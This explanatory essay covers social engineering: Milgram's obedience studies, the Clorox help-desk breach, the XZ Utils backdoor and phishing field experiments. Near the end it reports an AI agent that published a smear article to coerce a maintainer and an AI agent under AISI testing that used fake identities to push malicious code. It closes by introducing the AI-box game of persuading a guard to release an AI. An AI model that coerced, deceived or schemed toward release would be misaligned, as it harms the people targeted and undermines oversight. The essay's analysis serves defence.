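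The psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and thought his research was worthwhile, an explanation they call engaged followership. PsyPost's *Human obedience* (2012) summarises their view that terrible acts require enthusiasm as well as obedience.

Only the last of the experimenter's four replies was plainly an order, and nobody who heard it in Burger's replication continued. But only the most reluctant participants heard that reply, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney avoided the problem in 2014 by giving each participant just one kind of reply, in a milder task that involved choosing insulting words for groups of people. Appeals to science worked best and direct orders worst.

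Other results are harder for engaged followership to explain. If participants obeyed for the sake of science, a less scientific setting should have reduced obedience. When Milgram moved one version from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, 47.5% of participants obeyed fully, compared with 50% in the second run of the most similar Yale version. Textbooks often use a Yale figure of about 65% for this comparison instead. The 2025 replication also found no significant effect of location or framing. *The effect of experimenter identification on disobedience* (2026) concluded that identification with the experimenter could not by itself explain who disobeyed.

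Gina Perry, a psychologist who studied Milgram's archive at Yale and has criticised the experiments, found that the experimenter often departed from his four replies and in one case urged a participant to continue 26 times. Gibson (2013), in *‘The last possible resort’*, describes another tactic missing from the standard account, in which the experimenter left the room, supposedly to check that the learner was willing to go on. A participant who continued after that had received false reassurance as well as an order.

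Perry also argues that many participants saw through the pretext. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that Perry's team found that people who believed the shocks were real tended to disobey, while many who obeyed had doubts. In Milgram's own follow-up survey, 56% of participants said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks, and another 24% said they had probably believed it.

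Participants answered that survey after the experiment, when anyone who had gone to 450 volts had a strong motive to say he had never believed in it. Researchers have also studied 91 conversations recorded straight after the sessions. Jarrett (2017) reports in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous* that many obedient participants said they did not think the learner was coming to real harm. They may also have been making excuses, but they had less time to prepare them.

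Participants could doubt that the learner was in danger without thinking he was an actor. Some may have believed the shocks were real but trusted Yale not to let anyone get seriously hurt. Hofling's nurses reasoned in much the same way about the doctor's dose. If so, people obey authority partly because they take an instruction from a competent institution as evidence that the act is safe. Impostors can exploit this inference because it is usually correct.

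A re-analysis published in 2026 complicates all these explanations. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 recordings and checked whether participants followed the rules of the supposed memory test. Petrova (2026) reports in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* that none of the fully obedient participants followed the procedure throughout. On average, they broke a rule in 48.4% of the shock sequences, often by reading the next question while the learner was screaming. Participants who quit broke the rules in 30.6% of the sequences they completed.

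Kaposi and Sumeghy argue that the experiment was no longer a legitimate scientific study by then, and that the experimenter's silence about the broken rules put pressure on people to continue. This counts against the idea that participants were devoted to the research. But stress could also make a committed person rush and skip steps. Violations rose sharply once the learner began to protest loudly, and obedient participants heard more of those protests because they stayed longer, which could account for some of the gap between the two groups.

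In a separate article, Kaposi says that participants quit as soon as they found the experimenter rude. If that is right, an overbearing impostor may be easier to resist than a courteous one.

*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique published in July 2026, cites historical research suggesting that Milgram repeatedly refined his procedure to produce high rates of obedience. The 65% rate is therefore a poor guide to how often people obey harmful orders in daily life. It is more relevant to social engineering, because persistent attackers also change their approach until they find one that works.

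### Personality

In most versions of Milgram's experiment, some people obeyed and others refused under nearly identical conditions, so differences between people must have mattered. Researchers have had limited success in identifying those differences.

In 1966, Milgram and his former assistant Alan Elms compared 20 obedient and 20 defiant participants. The obedient group scored higher on a measure of authoritarianism, which includes respect for strong leaders and hostility to people who break conventions. A standard personality test showed few differences between the groups. The 2026 study of identification with the experimenter also linked disobedience to authoritarian attitudes and to how responsible people felt, but only in exploratory analyses, which are more likely to produce chance findings.

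Burger tested his participants' concern for other people's suffering. Those who were willing to go past 150 volts scored about the same as those who refused, so an employer could not have identified the refusers by their compassion.

In 2015, Laurent Bègue and colleagues published a study of 66 people who had taken part in a French version of the experiment, staged as a television game show. The researchers interviewed them eight months after the show, without mentioning that the interview was connected to it. People who were more agreeable and more conscientious had given stronger shocks. Employers usually want these traits, but an employee who has them may find it especially hard to refuse a superior or leave a task unfinished.

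The correlations in this research are modest, and the samples are small. A correlation of 0.3, for example, means that a trait accounts for about 9% of the variation in obedience. If it comes from a sample of 66, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.51.

Even a real correlation of 0.3 would be of limited use for choosing gatekeepers. Suppose half of all people would obey a harmful order, half have some trait, and the correlation between the two is 0.3. Then 65% of those with the trait would obey, and 35% of those without it. An employer who could measure the trait perfectly and hired only people without it would cut obedience from 50% to 35%. In Milgram's experiment, obedience fell from 65% to 10% when two colleagues refused.

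## Help desks and volunteer software maintainers

Help desk agents are there to help whoever calls, so a caller doesn't need to pose as a doctor or a police officer. The volunteers who maintain free software also spend much of their time on requests from strangers. Criminals bribed Coinbase's support agents, but the people who let attackers into Clorox and the XZ Utils software project apparently received nothing in return.

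### The calls to Clorox's help desk

Clorox, an American maker of bleach and other cleaning products, outsourced its IT service desk to Cognizant from 2013 to 2023. Attackers got into Clorox's network in August 2023, and Clorox sued Cognizant in July 2025. The following account of the calls is Clorox's, and no court has settled the dispute.

CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication* reports Clorox's claim that a criminal phoned the help desk and asked for login details, and that an agent gave them to him without asking any questions to verify his identity. The calls were recorded, and Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) describes three partial transcripts in the complaint. In one, the caller says he has no password and can't connect, and the agent offers him one. Today's General Counsel's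 *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (2025) reports that agents allegedly skipped identity checks twice in one day.

Cognitive Business News reports that, according to Clorox, the agent should have directed the caller to a self-service password tool or, failing that, confirmed his manager's name and his user ID. Clorox says the employee and the manager should also have received emails after any reset. CISO2CISO reports that Clorox says it asked for an updated procedure in February 2023, and that a Cognizant team leader later marked the job as done with the words "Educated the team".

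These steps are not equally strong. A manager's name is easy to find out, so a well-prepared impostor might have passed that check. The email to the manager would still have revealed a reset that nobody on her team had requested, but only after the attacker had the password. The self-service tool is probably the best step, because it involves no employee whom a caller could persuade to make an exception.

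The desk also handled multifactor logins, which require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Clorox alleges that on 11 August an agent reset an impostor's access to Okta, the service that managed its employees' logins. The second proof normally stops a thief who has only stolen a password, but it doesn't help if one agent will reset both the password and the second proof for the same caller.

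Clorox is claiming punitive damages plus $380 million, of which about $50 million is for the cleanup and most of the rest is for business it lost while its systems were down. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that Clorox's own security was inept. Both companies may be partly right. One employee's login should not be enough to cripple a large manufacturer, so other defences presumably failed too. But Cognizant's reply, as CRN quotes it, does not mention the recordings.

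In March 2026, a California judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation against Cognizant but let most of the suit continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* lists the other claims as breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith and gross negligence. The dismissed claim probably concerned the "Educated the team" assurance. Clorox still has to prove the remaining claims.

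Press accounts have linked a hacking group called Scattered Spider to attacks on the casino operator MGM Resorts and the British retailer Marks and Spencer. The MGM attack, in September 2023, reportedly began with a call to the company's help desk, and MGM estimated that the attack cut its earnings by about $100 million. Marks and Spencer expected the April 2025 attack to reduce its operating profit by about £300 million before insurance and savings. Its chairman told Parliament that the attackers got in through impersonation involving a third party.

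An outside expert quoted in the Reuters story that Insurance Journal carried said a fair assessment would need the full transcripts. If the hackers only had to call and ask, she said, it was negligence rather than social engineering. It can be both, since the caller posed as an employee. But the reported exchanges contain no threat, flattery or deadline. If they are typical of the calls, the caller needed only the agent's readiness to help.

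### Why an agent skips the check

Nobody has published the Cognizant agents' own accounts. BeyondMachines' *Clorox sues Cognizant over 2023 cyberattack*, a commentary on the case, points to the pressure on help desks to please callers and close requests fast. That pressure plausibly influenced the Cognizant agents, but this is a guess.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a help desk resets 20,000 passwords a year and that a proper identity check adds three minutes to each call. The checks would take 1,000 hours a year and cost $20,000 at $20 an hour for an agent's time. If one impostor could cost the client $380 million, the checks would pay for themselves by preventing one such attack every 19,000 years.

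The provider pays for the time its agents spend checking callers' identities, but the client suffers the loss from a break-in. A provider on a fixed fee therefore saves $20,000 by letting its agents skip the checks, unless a contract or a court makes it pay for break-ins. Clorox's lawsuit is partly an attempt to make its provider pay. The agent may have even less incentive to check. If her employer measures how quickly she finishes calls, three extra minutes count against her the same day, but she may work for years without speaking to an impostor.

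Asking a caller to prove who he is also feels rude, because it implies that he may be lying, and nearly every caller really is an employee who is locked out and probably in a hurry. In 2014, the psychologist Vanessa Bohns and her colleagues published experiments in which students asked strangers to do something slightly wrong, such as writing in a library book. More strangers agreed than the students had predicted, which the researchers thought was partly because saying no is awkward.

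A password reset also looks like a small favour. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When she had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, and 93% agreed if she gave the empty reason that she had to make copies. When she had 20 pages, 24% agreed in both cases. People apparently thought about the request only when agreeing meant a longer wait. Resetting a password takes a help desk agent little effort, so the agent may agree with as little thought, even though the reset could cost the client millions. However, only about 120 people took part in the experiment, and they stood to lose only a little time.

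An impostor can also try again after failing. An employee who turns down a bribe knows that someone has proposed a crime and can report it, but an agent whose caller can't name his manager knows only that the caller failed a check, which forgetful employees also do. If the agent ends the call and tells nobody, the caller can ring back and reach a colleague. Even if agents perform the check on 95% of calls, an impostor who calls ten times has a 40% chance of reaching someone who skips it. The desk can prevent this by recording failed checks where the next agent will see them.

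### XZ Utils

Anyone can usually propose changes to free software, and a maintainer decides which to accept. Lasse Collin designed the .xz file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, then continued to maintain XZ Utils, a set of file compression tools, as an unpaid hobby. Some widely used versions of Linux, the operating system that most servers run, loaded part of his code into the program that administrators use to log in remotely. Whoever controlled XZ Utils could therefore reach machines whose owners had probably never heard of it.

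*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) uses public records to reconstruct how an attacker got that control. In October 2021, an account called Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change, and later sent more. In April 2022, an account called Jigar Kumar began to complain that Collin was neglecting Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's changes. In May, an account called Dennis Ens asked whether the Java version of the software still had a maintainer. Collin apologised for being slow, said he had too little time and mentioned that Tan might take on a bigger role.

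Kumar went on to claim that Collin had lost interest and that nothing would improve until someone else took over. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. Ens then expressed sympathy and, in the same message, cited Collin's illness as a reason for him to hand over part of the project. By the end of June, Collin was describing Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

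Six months later Tan was adding code directly. According to The Intercept (2024), a co-maintainer could make changes without anyone's approval. Tan published a first release in March 2023 and changed an automated testing service's settings so that its bug reports went to Tan. In February 2024, Tan hid malicious code among test files that nobody was likely to read closely. The code created a backdoor, a hidden way in, that would have let the attacker run commands on an affected server without logging in.

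The journalist Brian Krebs observed that Kumar and Ens wrote from email addresses that appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, many people thought the two were sock puppets, fake accounts that make one person look like several. On its research site Securelist, the security company Kaspersky counts Tan, Kumar and Ens as three identities that pressed Collin to hand over the project. Nobody has publicly established who was behind them.

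Cox thinks the pressure worked, and it probably did. But Collin raised the idea of a bigger role for Tan on 19 May, and by then the timeline shows only one complaint from Kumar and one question from Ens. Collin was short of time, and Tan was competent and willing to work unpaid, so Collin might have promoted him without the pressure, and the later messages may mainly have made him do it sooner.

Fake critics are effective because a maintainer rarely hears from anyone else. Few people write to thank the author of a compression tool, so two accounts can pass for the whole community, and Ens claimed to speak for it. In Milgram's laboratory, two actors who refused to continue made it much easier for participants to refuse. Kumar and Ens did the reverse by making it seem that everyone but Collin found his caution unreasonable. LWN points out that open-source maintainers often get criticised for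 slowness, so nothing about the complaints seemed suspicious.

Collin was not careless about Tan, since he had seen months of good work before he gave Tan any power. That is more than a help desk knows about a caller. But good work is evidence of honesty only if a dishonest person would be less likely to do it. An attacker prepared to wait two years will send the same useful changes as an honest volunteer, so Tan's record could rule out only an impatient attacker. A test question like the one the Ferrari executive asked would not have helped, because Tan wasn't impersonating anyone Collin knew.

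The developers who assemble versions of Linux such as Debian and Fedora were also gatekeepers between Tan's release and the world's servers, because they choose which releases to include. Tan emailed a Fedora developer to get the new release accepted. An account called Hans Jansen, which had little other history, asked Debian to update, and Debian did so two days later. When testing tools reported errors in the new code, Tan published a supposed fix that misled people about the cause. These developers had good reason to trust an official release from an official maintainer, so their judgement depended on Collin's earlier judgement of Tan.

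Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident, according to bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor*. He noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should and looked into why. He reported the backdoor on 28 March 2024, less than five weeks after the first malicious release. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most of their users run.

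Nobody had asked Freund to approve anything. He owed Tan no gratitude, and he had a measurement that no explanation from Tan could change. But everyone who was supposed to approve the code had missed the backdoor, and Freund might have missed it too if it had run half a second faster.

### AI agents that press maintainers

The XZ attack took more than two years of skilled work on one project. That made the cost of pursuing one target, *C* in Herley's model, very high, so few projects would have been worth attacking. AI agents, programs that can write code and post messages with little supervision, could greatly lower that cost, and they have already added to maintainers' work.

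Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces his account of events in February 2026. Poor contributions from AI tools had been swamping the project, so it required every submission to involve a human who understood the code. When an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change, Shambaugh closed it as a matter of routine. The agent then looked through his past contributions and published an article that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy.

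The agent's article tried to coerce Shambaugh into accepting its code by threatening his reputation. It also appealed to many programmers' principle that a project should judge the code and not its author. Shambaugh didn't accept the code, but the article persuaded some readers. In a follow-up also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its article and not to his account.

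His reasons were better than the article suggested. He had set the task aside for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than the change itself would have taken him, because he wanted to give a new programmer some practice. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

It isn't certain that the agent acted on its own. Willison (2026) thought it might have, but noted that a person could easily have told it what to do. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's anonymous owner later came forward and said he had neither ordered the article nor read it before it appeared. But he had given the agent written instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down, and he left it running for six days after the article appeared. Shambaugh believes him about the article.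 A maintainer under attack faces the same pressure whether or not a person ordered it.

In July 2026, an AI agent that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

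### When refusing is the easier answer

A tired person tends to choose whatever takes the least effort, which in some jobs is refusing or doing nothing, so fatigue doesn't always make people comply. Collin's tiredness at first protected XZ Utils because changes waited a long time. Kumar's complaints then made waiting unpleasant, and when Tan offered to help, handing over control became a relief.

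| Gatekeeper | What refusing involved | What agreeing involved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clorox's help-desk agents (alleged) | Questioning a caller and perhaps turning him away | Resetting a password and ending the call | Agreed |
| Collin | Doing all the work himself while people complained | Sharing it with someone who had proved useful | Agreed |
| Shambaugh | Closing a request under an existing policy | Reviewing the code and taking responsibility for it | Refused |

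The stream of login requests on Joe Tidy's phone relied on the same thing, but he had a security team he could ring.

At matplotlib, a written rule saved Shambaugh work by letting him refuse without judging the agent's motives or inventing an excuse. Clorox says its help desk also had a written rule, but following that one made every call longer. If Clorox is right about the calls, nothing in the system stopped help desk staff from resetting a password before doing the check. The Singapore healthcare firm's rule was harder to skip because a payment could not go out without a physical signature.

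Shambaugh also had fellow maintainers with whom he could discuss the case, and he owed the agent nothing, whereas Collin had come to rely on Tan, the person he needed to be suspicious of. Timing may have mattered too. Shambaugh had already refused in public when the attack came, so giving in would have meant publicly reversing himself. The wish to look consistent usually helps an attacker who starts with small requests, but here it gave Shambaugh a reason to keep refusing. Collin had never refused Tan anything important, and he had promised Tan a bigger role, which made it harder to back out.

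Shambaugh might not have resisted a different attack. He thinks a smear like this one would work today on the right person, such as someone with a secret to protect. His project's policy worked only because MJ Rathbun was recognisably a machine. If it had posed as a human and sent matplotlib useful code for a year, as Tan did with XZ Utils, Shambaugh would have had no obvious reason to apply the policy.

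## How much people differ: field tests on hospital staff and older adults

Employers can measure how often people refuse by sending fake phishing emails to their own staff and recording what each recipient does. Well-known cases can't show this rate. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of phishing tests on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California.

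Each employee received a simulated phishing email about once a month, and anyone who clicked its link failed the test. In the first month 9.7% failed, and after eight months 56% had failed at least once. Hundreds of people passed the first seven tests and failed the eighth.

The ten emails used different pretexts, and their failure rates varied widely. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. The employer assigned the emails at random, so this gap comes from the emails and not from who received them. The same staff can therefore look careful or careless depending on which email the employer chooses.

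Many people who click on a phishing email go on to do something more dangerous. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, ran a similar experiment with a large logistics, finance and transport company, which sent eight emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. About 32% clicked at least once. In 73% of cases, the person who clicked then took a dangerous action, such as entering a password.

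### Does training help?

UC San Diego Health divided its staff at random into five groups. In four of them, people who failed a test saw a training page, while in the fifth they saw only an error message. The trained groups' average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. Training made almost no difference with the vacation email, which fooled 31.0% of the untrained group and between 29.9% and 32.0% of each trained group. Staff also had to take a yearly security course, but those who had just taken it failed about as often as those who were overdue.

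More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the sessions. People who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than people who saw one but didn't finish it. Those who finished may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who finished a page of static advice did no better afterwards. But an interactive exercise takes more effort, so finishing one may be a better sign of a careful person than finishing a page of advice.

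At the logistics company, training seems to have backfired. Employees who saw a training page after failing clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for a control group of about the same size. Lain and colleagues suggest that the page may have given people a false sense that the company was protecting them. A follow-up study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that training did help, but by reminding people that phishing exists rather than through its content, which few employees read.

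Other studies are more favourable to training. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a large benefit from a year of training in 20 organisations, compared with a round of emails sent beforehand. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* covers almost three million simulated emails. The median click rate was 25.1% in an institution's first five campaigns and 13.4% after its tenth. But one pretext can catch 17 times as many people as another, so a falling click rate may only mean that the later emails were easier to spot. The two experiments with untrained control groups avoid this problem. One found a small benefit from training, and the other found a small harm.

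### Telling a trait from bad luck

Some employees fail repeatedly. They may be more susceptible than their colleagues or just unlucky, and the number of repeat failures helps to show which.

If everyone has the same chance *p* of failing each of *n* independent tests, the share of people who fail exactly *k* of them is

*n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>

If everyone had a 5% chance of failing each of ten tests, 59.9% of people would never fail, 31.5% would fail once, 7.5% twice, and 1.2% three times or more. In a workforce of 10,000, about 115 people would fail at least three times and seem unusually susceptible, though they were no more susceptible than anyone else. Luck could not explain 500 people failing that often.

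The table applies the same reasoning to UC San Diego Health. The calculated columns assume that everyone received the eight most widely sent emails. The first calculated column also assumes that everyone has the average risk of failing each email, while the second assumes that a fifth of the staff are about four times as likely to click as the rest.

| Tests failed | Actual result | Same risk for everyone | A fifth at four times the risk |
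|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 56% | 66% | 57% |
| At least two | 25.9% | 25% | 25% |
| At least three | 9.8% | 5.5% | 11% |
| At least four | 3.5% | 0.75% | 4% |

If luck alone were involved, more people would have failed once and far fewer would have failed four times. The staff must have differed in some lasting way. The last column fits well, although other mixtures would too. Real risks probably vary by degree instead of falling into two groups. The high-risk fifth is close to the Office of Fair Trading psychologists' estimate that 10% to 20% of people are especially vulnerable to scams, but this could be a coincidence.

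In this calculation, about 47% of the careful majority fail at least one of the eight tests, and that group accounts for roughly half of all failures. A person's group would explain only about 8% of the variation in whether they clicked on a given email, and which email they received would explain about 6%. Figures this low are normal for an event that happens about one time in eight, and they are compatible with a fourfold difference in risk between the groups.

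Another way to separate a trait from luck is to see how people do on their next test. People who clicked only through bad luck should click at the average rate next time. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 17 campaigns covering 19,341 staff at a large American university. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.25% for people who had not.

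That gap has two possible causes. Some people may always be more likely to click, or the first click may itself make a second more likely, perhaps because nothing bad happened. Hydari and colleagues estimate that the first click raises the risk of a second by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. If the lower figure is right, stable differences between people explain 85% to 90% of the apparent persistence. The range is wide because stable differences are hard to measure with records of this kind.

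At the university's rates, an employer that watched only the people who clicked in the previous test would still miss about three-quarters of the clicks on the next email, because many more people passed that test than failed it.

### What repeat clickers have in common

Lasting differences between employees may come from the jobs they stay in rather than from their character. At the logistics company, the people who clicked most were those, such as shop staff at a till, who used computers all day but mainly for one specialised program. Office workers and people who rarely used a computer did not differ significantly from each other. Women clicked more than men in some jobs and less in others, and gender had no effect of its own.

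*Why Employees (Still) Click on Phishing Links* (Jalali, Bruckes and colleagues, 2020) compared 397 hospital employees' survey answers with their behaviour in phishing tests. Employees' stated intention to follow security rules did not predict whether they clicked, but those with heavier workloads clicked more.

The situation at the moment of the request can have a larger effect than either. Lain and colleagues had the company put a warning above the simulated emails for two-thirds of its staff. Staff clicked on about 10% of the emails without a warning and about 3.5% of those with one. A longer warning that explained what was suspicious worked no better than a short one. In practice, though, a warning appears only if a filter has already flagged the email.

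The warnings also complicate the search for repeat clickers. At this company, 9.8% of employees clicked twice or more. Chance alone would have produced roughly 8%, after accounting for the fact that only some employees saw warnings. A few employees were clearly more susceptible, including one who fell for six of the eight emails, but a list of everyone who clicked twice would mostly contain people who were unlucky or had not seen a warning.

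Repeat clickers may be more open to some pretexts than others. At the university, clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by about 4 percentage points if the two shared no persuasion cues, such as urgency or curiosity, and by about 11 points if their cues were identical. Hydari and colleagues conclude that susceptibility is "a bundle of distinct vulnerabilities". An employee who always spots fake invoices might still fall for a fake message from the personnel department.

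Canham, Dawkins and Jacobs (2024), in *Not All Victims Are Created Equal*, found that repeat clickers checked their email more often than other people, although they spent less time working online. They enjoyed effortful thinking less and believed more strongly that they controlled what happened to them. In an exploratory comparison with more careful colleagues, repeat clickers were more confident that they could recognise phishing. Both groups could name the warning signs, so the repeat clickers seem to have known them but not used them. The sample was small, but the finding is consistent with *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, which describes phishing as a problem of attention more than knowledge, even for the most susceptible employees.

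### A fake government agency

Most evidence about how easily older people are deceived comes from complaints and surveys, which miss victims who are ashamed or never realised what happened. Yu, Mottola and colleagues ran a fake scam instead, reported in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023). In late 2021, they contacted 644 people in the Chicago area who were already in a long-term study of ageing. Their average age was 85.6.

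The researchers invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force" and claimed that someone had made suspicious changes to each person's benefits file. Everyone got letters and up to two phone calls from a live agent, and 223 people also got emails. The agent asked participants to confirm personal details. They had not agreed to this particular experiment, and the pandemic disrupted the researchers' plans to explain it to them afterwards.

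Most people, 441 of the 644, neither answered the calls nor phoned the agency. Another 97 spoke to the agent but expressed doubt and gave no personal information. The remaining 106, or 16.4%, either gave personal information or cooperated without expressing doubt. About 12% of all participants gave personal information, and close to 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

The 16.4% understates how persuasive the story was, because two-thirds of the participants never heard the agent tell it. Among the 203 who did, 52% cooperated. Of the 17 who rang the agency themselves, 12 cooperated. As in Herley's model of advance-fee letters, people who respond to the first message are better targets than people the fraudster has to chase.

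Yu and colleagues think a real fraudster would succeed more often by naming a real agency and applying more pressure. But other features of the experiment may have inflated the result. A person could count as cooperating just by talking to the agent without objecting, and people who had spent years answering a research team's personal questions may have found another official-sounding call normal.

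| | Never spoke to the agent | Voiced doubt | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 441 | 97 | 106 |
| Average age | 85.5 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| Had dementia | 14.3% | 4.1% | 14.2% |
| Financial literacy (out of 100) | 74.7 | 80.0 | 72.8 |
| Unawareness of scams (1 to 7) | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.55 |
| Loneliness score | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

The groups differed most clearly in their awareness of scams. They also differed in financial literacy and general mental ability, but not significantly once the researchers excluded people with dementia. They did not differ detectably in age, education, income, loneliness, general trust in others, or measures related to impulsivity, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. People who said they had been defrauded before were no more likely to cooperate than anyone else.

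Even awareness of scams was a weak predictor. Judging by the averages in the table and the spread of scores, it accounts for about 3% of the variation between the groups, while financial literacy and mental ability account for about 1% each. If we randomly picked one person who cooperated and one who voiced doubt, the one who cooperated would be less aware of scams about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

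Mental decline may not increase the risk steadily. *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* (2021) found that, among older people with some decline, those whose minds worked better were more vulnerable. They could still follow a fraudster's story, which people with more severe decline might not manage. The study found no significant link between vulnerability and inhibition, the ability to hold back an impulse. But it measured vulnerability with a short questionnaire rather than by observing how people responded to a fraud.

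Age has no simple effect at work either. At the logistics company, employees aged 18 and 19 were the most likely to click. Those in their fifties did worse than both those in their twenties and those over 60.

### Questionnaires

A questionnaire that identified susceptible people would be useful to employers, who can't easily try out a fraud on every job applicant. In *We will make you like our research*, Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018) combined existing psychological tests into the Susceptibility to Persuasion-II scale. Its 54 items form ten subscales covering traits such as self-control, sensation seeking and the enjoyment of effortful thinking.

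Having separate subscales makes sense if people have different weaknesses. Modic and colleagues also report that the scale is reliable, meaning that its scores are consistent, but consistent scores don't necessarily predict who will wire money to an impostor. The scale relies on how people describe themselves, and hospital employees' good intentions did not predict whether they clicked. Job applicants would also have a reason to present themselves as cautious.

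A test of behaviour is harder to fake. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018) gave people 40 emails, some genuine and some fraudulent, and asked how malicious each seemed and what they would do with it. The genuine emails matter because a gatekeeper also has to approve honest requests. But people who know they are judging emails are more alert than people clearing an inbox between meetings.

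Research on personality has produced few dependable results. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* describes one study in which anxious, emotionally unstable people responded more to prize emails, and another in which such people were so wary that they mistook legitimate emails for phishing. *A review of organization-oriented phishing research* (2024) reports that conscientious people behave more securely. In the French obedience experiment, however, conscientious participants gave stronger shocks. Conscientiousness might protect someone from a sloppy email but make them more likely to obey a convincing superior.

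No questionnaire score or personality trait in this research is accurate enough to certify someone as a safe gatekeeper. Records of past behaviour are only slightly better. Hydari and colleagues' statistical model included each employee's earlier clicks, job status and department, and the email they received. Its pseudo-*R*², roughly the share of variation explained, was only about 0.10.

### Are people gullible?

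The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* that people are much harder to fool than most of us think. If believing what they heard had regularly harmed listeners, he reasons, they would have evolved to stop listening, and human communication could not have survived. People must therefore have defenses, which he calls open vigilance. They compare a claim with what they already know and consider whether the speaker is competent and whose interests the speaker serves.

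Mercier also points out that propaganda, advertising and election campaigns mostly change few minds. He thinks people more often err by rejecting good information than by accepting bad. People rarely act on many of the false beliefs that do spread, such as wild rumours, so these beliefs do them little harm.

Some of the field evidence supports him. Hospital staff ignored about 87% of the fake emails, and nearly half of the older people who spoke to the false agent expressed doubt. The vacation email's success is also easier to explain by its plausibility than by foolishness. Employers do write to their staff about vacation, and staff are nearly always right to trust such messages.

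But a low click rate doesn't prove that people are vigilant, because many never read the email. In the campaigns where the university tracked opens, staff opened only 35% of the messages. The click rate across all campaigns was 12.5%, so the rate among people who opened an email could be nearly three times as high. Similarly, the older adults who did not pick up the phone were safe from the agent, but nobody knows whether they would have doubted her.

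Mercier's argument is also weakest where social engineers concentrate their effort. If people judge a request by how well it fits what they know, an attacker who has studied a company can write one that fits. This kind of vigilance stops most lies most of the time, which is enough for everyday life but not for a gatekeeper, who has to stop lies designed to get past her.

### One compliant person is enough

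Even if Mercier is right about the average person, an attacker can approach many people and may need only one of them to comply. With 50 employees who each independently have a 2% chance of complying, his chance of success is

1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 64%

If training halved the risk to 1% per person, his chance would still be 39%. To keep it below 5%, the employer would need people who comply only about one time in 1,000. None of the ten emails at UC San Diego Health had a failure rate close to that low. An attacker who sent the vacation email to just five people would have an 84% chance of getting at least one click.

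Differences between people make this worse. Suppose 49 of the 50 employees have a 1% chance of complying and the last has a 51% chance. The average is still 2%, but the chance that at least one complies rises to 70%. An attacker who can identify the last employee has a 51% chance of succeeding on the first attempt. An employer that knows only the average can't tell these two workforces apart.

As with offers of bribes, though, people who refuse can raise the alarm. Employees of the logistics company reported about 9% of the simulated emails as suspicious. At that rate, an email sent to 50 people would almost certainly produce at least one report, and Lain and colleagues found that reports could reveal a new campaign within minutes. If the security team could delete the email from every inbox the moment the first report arrived, the attacker would succeed only if someone complied before anyone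 reported him. With a 2% chance of complying and a 9% chance of reporting, the probability of that is

0.02/(0.02 + 0.09) ≈ 18%

No security team is that fast, so the true figure would be between 18% and 64%. The calculation also assumes that the attacker sends the same email to everyone. If he phones employees one at a time with a different story for each, one employee's report protects the others much less.

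## The AI-box game: talking a guard into releasing an AI

Several gatekeepers in the AI-box game have lost even though they knew what the other player wanted, had resolved in advance to refuse, and only had to keep refusing for about two hours. Most people who open a phishing email, by contrast, aren't expecting an attack and give it only a moment's thought.

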